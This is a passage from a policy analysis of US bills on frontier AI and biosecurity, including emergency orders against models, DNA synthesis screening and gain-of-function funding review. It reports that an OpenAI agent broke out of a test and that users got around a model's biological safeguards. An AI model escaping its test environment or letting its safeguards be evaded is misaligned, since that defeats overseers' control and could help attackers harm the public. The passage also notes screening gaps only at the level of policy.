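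Gathering the evidence would take longer than issuing the order. The arrested man would no longer be a danger, so the Secretary would have to conclude that the model could soon help someone else harm more than 50 people. Officials could test this by asking the model his questions again. If it still answered them, and the answers were not publicly available, a preliminary determination would be easy to defend. If the company had already blocked such requests, the Secretary would have to show that users could get around the block. The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent. The power would therefore matter most against a company that denied the problem or could not fix it.

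The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that let a model keep running but barred it from answering questions about toxins or serving users who had not proved their identity. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them on the restricted activity. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to models later trained in substantial part on its outputs.

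Those provisions would be less effective against an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer would have to stop distributing it, but the order would probably not bind a stranger already running a copy, because he is not acting in concert with the developer. Officials would also struggle to find the copies. The Secretary could not use section 8 against a small model trained only on biological data, a DNA supplier or a laboratory. A foreign developer that did business in the United States could receive an order, but a court in Washington might have no way to enforce it.

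Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through its procedure. AI companies would probably welcome this protection. Washington has already acted without such a procedure, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the act were law and officials issued such an order on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8, the order would be unenforceable and the company could sue.

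Giving one person this power risks both inaction and abuse. The Secretary may act but does not have to, even when a verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk within the required 72 hours. If the Secretary refused to act after a biological attack, no other federal official could do so on the same ground. A Secretary with a grudge against a company could shut down its main product for up to 45 days before any court could examine the evidence.

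### The Senate draft and the role of a judge

In the Senate, John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) negotiated a draft bill aimed at biological and nuclear threats. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The talks then stalled, and the text remains unpublished. Press reports describe a duty of care for developers, government testing, a court-supervised way to block models, and preemption of state laws.

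A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. The draft resembles California's vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53, because a company could follow its own published plan and still breach that duty. After the Chicago attack, lawyers would argue over whether a reasonable developer would have noticed that a beginner had been asking about a toxin for months. How much the duty helped the victims would depend on who could sue and whether the preemption clause also blocked state-law claims.

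Government testers may be better than private ones at assessing biological and nuclear weapons risks because they can use classified information to judge whether a model's advice would work. Testing is currently voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). If testing were required and an attack occurred, officials would already have their own record of what the model could do and would not have to rely on the developer's account.

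Court supervision would make it harder for an official to punish a disfavored company, but it could also cause delays. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but government lawyers would first have to gather evidence about both a pathogen and a model, then persuade a judge who might know little about either.

Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to CNA, which cited a Politico report of October 2026. Evaluators registered with the department would have to warn it within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Help with a chemical attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would therefore not qualify.

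Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes independent safety tests before release and government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. After a biological attack, the authority to block models would be the relevant part. The waiting period addresses a different danger, that AI systems will improve too fast for people to supervise them.

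### Other federal proposals

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session.

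The bill fits a biological attack less well than its name suggests. Lieu and Moran wrote it after one of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, but in a biological attack, the AI may do exactly what the attacker asks. The bill also covers a system only if an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. By that description, it probably would not cover a model released a few months before an attack. Like SB 1047's shutdown rule, the bill also could not stop copies that people had downloaded.

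The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would require developers to comply with a federal testing program before releasing a covered system. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons, would run the program. Tests could be classified and would include the risk that an adversary might turn a system into a weapon. A developer that deployed a covered system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. A developer could comply without passing a test, so the bill would not necessarily keep a dangerous model off the market.

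If the program had existed before an attack, investigators could have compared its results with the attacker's conversations. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing based on the tests. An attack could draw attention to that plan, but Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

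S. 5105 concerns antitrust law and the sharing of information about risks. Competitors that exchange information or agree to hold back a product can face antitrust suits. If one company closed the account of a man asking about toxins, a clear exemption could make its lawyers more willing to let it warn other companies before he tried their models. Such warnings would help most while a plot was still under way, but an exemption alone would not require companies to send them.

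Senators Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell have put forward frameworks for legislation, which would have to be drafted as bills before they could become law. After an incident, their staffs would have to do that drafting while other sponsors already had bills to offer. But Warner is a senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee and Cantwell on the Commerce Committee, so they could put parts of their frameworks into someone else's bill.

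The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is a little further along. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors could therefore use an incident to decide how the emergency authority should work, whereas Obernolte and Trahan had to settle that in advance.

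The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most far-reaching of these bills, but it would probably gain the least support from a biological incident. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, want to outlaw AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Sanders has proposed prison terms of 20 years for people who develop them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The ban would not cover a chatbot that helped a poisoner correct mistakes but was not superintelligent. The sponsors could still present an attack as a warning about what stronger systems might do.

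### Who should write the rules

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the provision's targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers.

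The list of subjects omits the strongest measures states have considered. New York's abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models does not concern disclosure, auditing or reporting. A state could therefore probably still pass such a ban after an attack, although companies would argue that obeying it requires the kind of evaluation that section 9 reserves to the federal government. Whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they govern how a company treats its employees. Victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary state law.

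The clause could cause two problems soon after enactment. First, "new" might mean any obligation beyond federal law, as Trahan's office evidently assumes, or only obligations that a state adopts later, in which case SB 53 would survive. Second, the clause would take effect at once, while the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to open the channel for incident reports. If an attack happened before the channel opened and the broader reading prevailed, the developer might not have to tell either the states or the Commerce Department. It would have to alert the police within 24 hours only if the incident still threatened someone's life or safety.

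Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different ones. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's assumptions.

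These figures cover all AI laws, so they are weak evidence about frontier safety. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and their definitions nearly match. Biological weapons are a better argument for a federal rule. An attack in Chicago could involve a company in California and victims who flew home to a dozen states. One federal office with access to intelligence could connect a company's report to other evidence faster than three state offices could, provided it had the staff and was willing to act.

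The White House also wants preemption, but with less regulation in return. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act would have an Under Secretary write binding rules, which seems hard to reconcile with that framework. Congress has also resisted preemption on its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

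Opponents have directed many of their objections at the president. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored Illinois's SB 315, dismissed Trump's threats against state AI laws, saying Illinois is "pretty independent" (Fox 32 Chicago, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That argument does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can preempt state law by statute. Opponents of the bill have to argue instead that its federal rules would be too weak, or that states could not improve on them.

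The bill's history supports the second objection. The bill's yearly audit closely follows the one Illinois added to California's model. If section 9(b) had been in force in 2025, Illinois could not have enacted the requirement that Obernolte and Trahan later adopted. A state that discovered a gap after a biological attack would have to persuade Congress to close it, and Obernolte himself has called the progress of his AI bills "frustratingly slow".

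Trahan has moved toward the critics. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want a floor. Trahan's revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. She has not published the full text. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

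A floor requires someone to decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours. Illinois's law is harder to compare. It matches the federal deadline and also requires reports to the state's own emergency agency, but it limits its CBRN clause to expert-level help, which the federal bill does not. A court comparing whole statutes might reach a different answer from one comparing them clause by clause. After an attack, a developer unsure which law applied would be safest reporting to every office, but the industry wanted Congress to end that duplication.

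## Federal bills on biosecurity and life-science research

After a biological attack, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would argue that an AI company had let its model help the attacker. Other members of Congress would offer bills about a different failure, such as a company selling the attacker synthetic DNA without checking who he was, or a federal agency funding the experiment that produced the pathogen. Those bills put duties on DNA suppliers and research funders, not on AI companies. Even if the attacker had also used a chatbot, one of these bills could become law while the AI bills stayed in committee.

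### Why these bills compete with the AI bills

Suppose the Chicago attacker imagined earlier had ordered the gene for his toxin online as well as getting advice from a frontier model. A check by either the DNA supplier or the AI company might have stopped him, so the sponsors of both bills could truthfully claim that theirs would have applied. The DNA bill's sponsors would have the simpler story, because investigators could learn from a sales record whether the supplier had checked its customer, but might argue for months about whether the model's help was expert-level. But if he had extracted the toxin from a plant, there would have been no DNA order to check.

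Bills on DNA sales also have no harm threshold. A supplier that skipped its checks would break the rules even if police arrested the buyer before he hurt anyone. A foiled plot therefore fits these bills better than it fits the state laws on frontier models, which usually wouldn't require the developer to report it.

The bills would also compete for the same people's time. The main DNA bill is in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Its House counterpart and the FRONTIER Act are both in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Amy Klobuchar is a sponsor of the DNA bill and is helping negotiate the Senate draft on catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would write the rules under both the DNA bill and the FRONTIER Act.

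Congress could pass the AI bills and the DNA bills together, since they don't conflict. But AI companies have a reason to prefer the DNA bills, which would cost them little. A company under pressure after an attack could sincerely support checks on DNA orders and still benefit if Congress decided those checks were enough.

| Bill | What it would restrict | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Sales of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of machines that make them | In the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2026 |
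| H.R. 10197, on the same subject | Sales of synthetic DNA and RNA | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since August 2026 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Nothing | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| Risky Research Review Act (S. 854) | Federal money for high-risk research on pathogens | Out of committee and on the Senate calendar since September 2025 |
| S. 3952 and S. 4363, on standards and risk assessment | Nothing | Introduced |
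| Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Nothing | Introduced in both chambers in June 2026 |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) | Nothing | Introduced in both chambers |

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026. It would make synthesis screening compulsory. Suppliers that screen compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. Most suppliers that screen today follow a voluntary protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

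The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States. It would also apply to companies that make or resell synthesis equipment, including benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Foreign companies with American customers would have to comply, but American companies that sell only abroad would not.

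The Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to write the rules. If the president signed the bill on 1 April 2027 in response to an attack, suppliers might have no new duties until April 2028. The rules must include:

- a list of "sequences of concern", with a fast procedure for adding new ones provisionally;
- a requirement to screen orders against that list, giving priority to sequences that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential;
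- a requirement to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy;
- a way for suppliers to share information on suspicious orders without exposing customers' data, so that they can detect someone who splits an order among several companies;
- audits, including test orders at random intervals that imitate an attacker's.

The bill does not set a minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must screen, so the department would have to decide whether to set one, and at what length. The choice matters because an attacker can join short pieces into a longer sequence. The department must review its rules at least every two years.

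A supplier that failed an audit would get a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its certification. Anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from suppliers that comply, so a company that lost its certification would lose university customers at once. The bill does not expressly stop it from selling to private customers. To stop those sales, the Attorney General would have to sue for a court order.

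A court could also award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, limits that rise with inflation. These suits cover only failures to screen orders or customers. A federally funded researcher who knowingly bought from an uncertified supplier would break the rules, but the Attorney General could not sue under this section. The enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, a small drafting error that suggests no committee has yet worked through the text.

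To limit the burden on research, the department must exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers speed up orders from established institutions such as universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, would test screening methods and research models that predict what a sequence does. Such models could help identify dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on the list.

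Under the bill, NIST would also set up a "governance sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them. Within 90 days of enactment, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have to review all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers and plan how to streamline them. In the bill's findings, Cotton and Klobuchar call screening a "stopgap" until that wider strategy is ready.

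The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed it as a response to fears that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain, according to Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. The omission probably helps the bill by keeping it out of the argument over whether Congress should regulate AI companies. The bill also does not preempt state law, the issue that divided Obernolte and Trahan.

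### Supporters, objections and rival screening bills

The companies the bill would regulate are among its supporters. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists endorsements from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, gives the commercial reason in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writing that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. A law requiring screening would remove that advantage.

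In June 2026, life scientists, biotechnology firms, AI companies and other experts made the same request in an open letter to Congress, asking it to make screening mandatory for both DNA orders and synthesis equipment. Some members of the gene synthesis consortium signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The letter is good evidence that the industry would not fight a mandate, since the signatories included companies that would have to obey it. But they supported mandatory screening only in principle, which leaves open which agency would write the rules and how short a sequence suppliers would have to check.

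Several weeks later the House passed H.R. 3029, which contains no mandate. The bill, from Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, directs NIST to improve screening tools and standards, and to convene companies, universities and nonprofits to agree on best practices. It authorizes $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. In the debate on 20 July, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, told members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime" (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). The House approved it without a recorded vote, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds support.

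H.R. 3029 is the only one of these bills to have passed a chamber. The Senate could replace its text with that of S. 3741 and send it back to the House, saving the months that a new bill would spend in House committees. Senators who opposed a mandate could just as easily pass H.R. 3029 unchanged after an attack and present it as the response, although it would not have required the attacker's supplier to do anything.

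AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes another rival, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would also make screening mandatory. H.R. 10197 reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, treats H.R. 10197 as the House counterpart of S. 3741 but not as a copy of it. The House bill's official title refers to "interstate and foreign commerce", so it may cover the exports that S. 3741 leaves out. Kingdon listed the failure to settle on a single alternative among the reasons that policy windows close, and even those who agree on mandatory screening have more than one bill.

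Most of the objections to S. 3741 are that it would do too little. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new techniques can assemble whole genomes from very short pieces of DNA, and conclude that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also think that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. They write for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening. Sentinel Bio is working on ways to screen shorter pieces, but says that it may give screening a lower priority if the technology moves too far. Opponents could quote this concession from some of the policy's strongest advocates after an attack that got past a supplier's checks.

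In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Melissa Hopkins (2026) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security attributes the policy's momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and earlier biosecurity incidents. The obstacles she lists include gridlock in Congress, the limits of what the United States can control abroad, and regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The suppliers' enthusiasm makes that last worry reasonable, since a large company with a screening department could favor rules that a small competitor cannot afford.

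None of these objections resembles the organized campaign against SB 1047. The bill's main weakness is that few members of Congress treat it as urgent, which a biological incident could well change. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported that members of the House's biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority but did not plan to push new legislation before the end of the year.

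### What the White House has done about DNA orders

The White House issued its own screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by a May 2025 executive order. The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that certified suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The software must alert federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job the software has not authorized,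 apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

In some respects this policy is stricter than S. 3741, which does not require reports to the FBI or machines that refuse jobs. But it applies only to federally funded research. A private company, hobbyist or terrorist without a grant can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. Congress could cover those sales, because its power to regulate commerce does not depend on who pays for the research. A later president could also rewrite or withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

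Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps in interviews with *Science*, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes in Chinese. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new synthesizers, while many older ones remain in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out in time. S. 3741 would not solve this funding problem because it authorizes no money.

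If an attack happened in the next year, both opponents and supporters of S. 3741 could cite the policy. Opponents could ask Congress to wait until October 2027 and see how it works. Supporters could say that the government had already designed the system and that Congress only had to extend it to everyone. The supporters' argument would be very strong if the attacker had no federal funding and had bought from an uncertified supplier, because that is the gap the bill fills. It would be weaker if a certified supplier had checked the order and missed the danger.

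Congress would still have to reconcile S. 3741 with the policy. The bill replaces only voluntary federal guidance, so the November rules for grantees would probably remain, and suppliers might have to follow two lists of dangerous sequences, one from the Commerce Department and one from NIST. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill, with Commerce writing the rules and NIST testing the software, and to aim for passage early in the next Congress. That plan is realistic if no incident occurs, but the merged text would not be ready if one happened this month.

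### The Risky Research Review Act

S. 854 would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency that would decide whether the government may fund high-risk research. Its decisions would bind every federal agency. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the bill in March 2025 with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat.

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) defines two kinds of high-risk research. One is gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a high-consequence pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The other is "dual use research of concern" on such a pathogen, meaning work that someone could misuse with little or no modification. Examples include making a virus resistant to vaccines and recreating an extinct one. The list of pathogens covers Ebola, smallpox, plague and the group of coronaviruses that includes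 the cause of COVID-19, but not ordinary seasonal influenza.

The president would appoint nine members: an executive director whom the Senate must confirm, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The other eight could not come from government, and the president could remove a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Every applicant for federal life-science funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work is high-risk. That would add a legal risk for thousands of biologists whose research does not involve dangerous pathogens.

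Starting 180 days after enactment, the bill would bar agencies from funding high-risk research without the Board's approval, but the Board would have 270 days to begin its reviews. If the president signed the bill on 1 April 2027, the ban would begin on 28 September, and the Board might not consider an application until 27 December. In that case, agencies could not fund any new high-risk research for those three months, including urgent work on the pathogen that caused the incident.

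S. 854 would apply to fewer laboratory accidents than people might expect, because it controls which experiments receive federal money and sets no rules for protective equipment, ventilation or training. The federal select agent program already regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. If a worker caught an infection in a privately funded laboratory, or during routine testing in a federal one, the Board would never have reviewed the work. The bill would be most relevant if a pathogen escaped after a federally funded experiment had made it more dangerous.

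Even so, S. 854 has an advantage over the other federal bills with restrictions because it has already cleared committee. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which Paul chairs, reported it to the full Senate without changes on 17 September 2025. After an accident, it would need only floor time or unanimous consent in the Senate, with no committee hearing or negotiation over the text. The bill also does well on the test of sponsors with power, since Paul is a chairman and has a partner from the other party. But it has waited on the calendar for more than a year without a vote, which suggests that the Senate's leaders do not consider it a priority, and it will lose its place on 3 January 2027.

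A White House policy dated 20 July 2026 addresses part of the same subject by prohibiting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy covers any biological agent, not only listed pathogens. Research that may fall under the ban can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body outside the funding agencies. Institutions must check all their current and proposed life-science research, and a violation can lead to the loss of funding eligibility for up to five years.

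Paul could therefore no longer say after an accident that nobody outside the funding agencies reviews these experiments. He could still say that a president can abolish the reviewing body with a signature, while only Congress could abolish his Board. That argument is sound, but it concerns how long the protection will last, and in the weeks after an accident it would win fewer votes than the discovery that no protection existed.

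### Bills on the biological risks of AI itself

In 2023 Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on AI and public health emergencies. One would have directed the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological weapons, and the other called for a strategy to prepare for such threats. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 update on AI and biosecurity does not name a successor to either.

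The closest substitutes it describes are parts of broader bills. S. 4363 would have the next national biodefense threat assessment examine engineering biology (the redesign of organisms for a purpose) and ways to modernize the laws that govern it. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, with provisions to guard against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. H.R. 3029 would add the risks of AI to NIST's work on standards for engineering biology.

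These measures would require studies and standards but leave companies free to release whatever they choose. That makes them easy to pass after an incident and appealing to members who want to respond without a fight. An assessment would still be useful if it came before an attack, because investigators disagree about how much help current models give. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that users had gotten around its models' biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. An official assessment could have tested whether the models gave them anything dangerous.

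The largest gap concerns specialized biological AI models, which design proteins or DNA sequences. The FRONTIER Act would not cover most of them, because they are too small to count as frontier models. The July policy on research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country or other entity of concern, and the November policy imposes duties on suppliers and customers. S. 854 might cover some of these models, since its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, but only if the government funded the work and it involved a listed pathogen.

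An attacker who designed a sequence with such a model would normally still need someone else to make the DNA, or a machine to make it. Mandatory screening would therefore be the main federal control on that kind of attack, even though it is not an AI law. But according to NIST, current screening tools might not recognize a dangerous sequence designed by AI. To address this, S. 3741 provides for research on better prediction, which could take years.

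### The bills that OpenAI endorsed

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, which both concern biological data, and the SCALE Biology Act. The three bills mainly promote research, although the headline of NDTV's report on the endorsements, *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026), suggests protection against weapons.

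The Web of Biological Data Act would create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially federally managed or funded data. According to NSCEB (2026), the biotechnology commission's newsletter, researchers would then spend less time preparing data and more time training models and designing new biological functions. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST set definitions and standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Neither description includes any limit on who may use the data or what a company may do with a model trained on it. The SCALE Biology Act appears to concern expanding biotechnology production, judging by the subjects the commission lists for the group of bills that includes it, and those subjects don't suggest any restriction either.

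After a biological attack, sponsors would find it hard to present these bills as a response. Better access to data helps people develop vaccines and detection methods, but it could also help someone build a model that designs harmful sequences. A legislator might respond to an attack by proposing access controls for data on the most dangerous pathogens, and the sponsors would then be defending their bills instead of using the public attention to pass them.

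Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, endorsed the same three bills as OpenAI, a fourth on biological data, and S. 3741. OpenAI's list did not include S. 3741, and the three bills on it would have placed no duty on OpenAI, DNA suppliers or laboratories. The omission is not evidence that OpenAI opposes mandatory screening, since a company may have many reasons for the timing of an endorsement.

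Two more bills on data, introduced on 24 September, are meant to protect it. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* summarizes them. One would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to plan how to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure. The other would make the department's cybersecurity agency responsible for the security of genetic data systems. The bills would suit a response to an incident in which hackers stole genetic data or disabled a vaccine factory, but they would do nothing to stop a person who already had a pathogen. Biotechnology companies would have little reason to oppose them because the duties fall on the government.

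Bills like these have a good record of becoming law inside larger ones. By the biotechnology commission's count, Congress had enacted 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations by August 2026. The BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal dealings with biotechnology companies tied to foreign adversaries, became law in December 2025 as section 851 of the annual defense bill, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. Its passage shows that restrictions, as well as research programs, can become law this way. The commission also endorses S. 3741, but the biotechnology provisions it highlighted in the committee versions of this year's defense bill concern prizes, manufacturing and procurement, not mandatory screening.

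## What earlier biological incidents did for bills already drafted

Three biological or chemical incidents since 1984 have led Congress to pass new laws within about 18 months: the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria in Ohio, and the anthrax letters. Each happened within two months of a larger attack on American soil, the Oklahoma City bombing of 19 April 1995 or the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Incidents that did not occur close to such an attack led to hearings, executive orders or bills that stalled.

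The table shows the number of days from each incident to the president's signature. For the anthrax letters, the count starts on 4 October 2001, when officials announced the first case.

| Incident | Casualties | Text drafted beforehand? | Vehicle | Days to signature | What the law left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 20 March 1995 | 12 dead at the time, 5,510 people seen at hospitals | No | Annual defense bill for 1997 | 553 | Any limit on who could make or hold chemical agents |
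| Mail-order plague, May 1995 | None | No | Antiterrorism bill prompted by Oklahoma City | 330 to 360 | Possession of pathogens |
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 (section 817) | 5 dead, 17 others ill | Yes, a bill from October 2000 | USA PATRIOT Act | 22 | Registration of people and laboratories holding pathogens |
| Anthrax letters (Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act) | Same | Partly, a public health law from November 2000 | Its own bill | 251 | Continuing checks on the reliability of approved scientists |
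| Ricin letters, 2003 to 2020 | No deaths | Existing criminal law already applied | None | No law | Not applicable |
| Federal laboratory lapses, summer 2014 | Dozens possibly exposed, none ill | Yes, a biosafety bill from 2009 | None | No law | Not applicable |
| Unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, found December 2022 | None known | No | None | No law | Not applicable |

### The plague order and the 1996 law

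In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, faxed a Maryland supplier an order for three vials of plague bacteria on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. When he phoned to complain about slow delivery, a sales representative grew suspicious and the company alerted officials. Police found the vials in the glove compartment of his car, still packed as shipped. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false letterhead.

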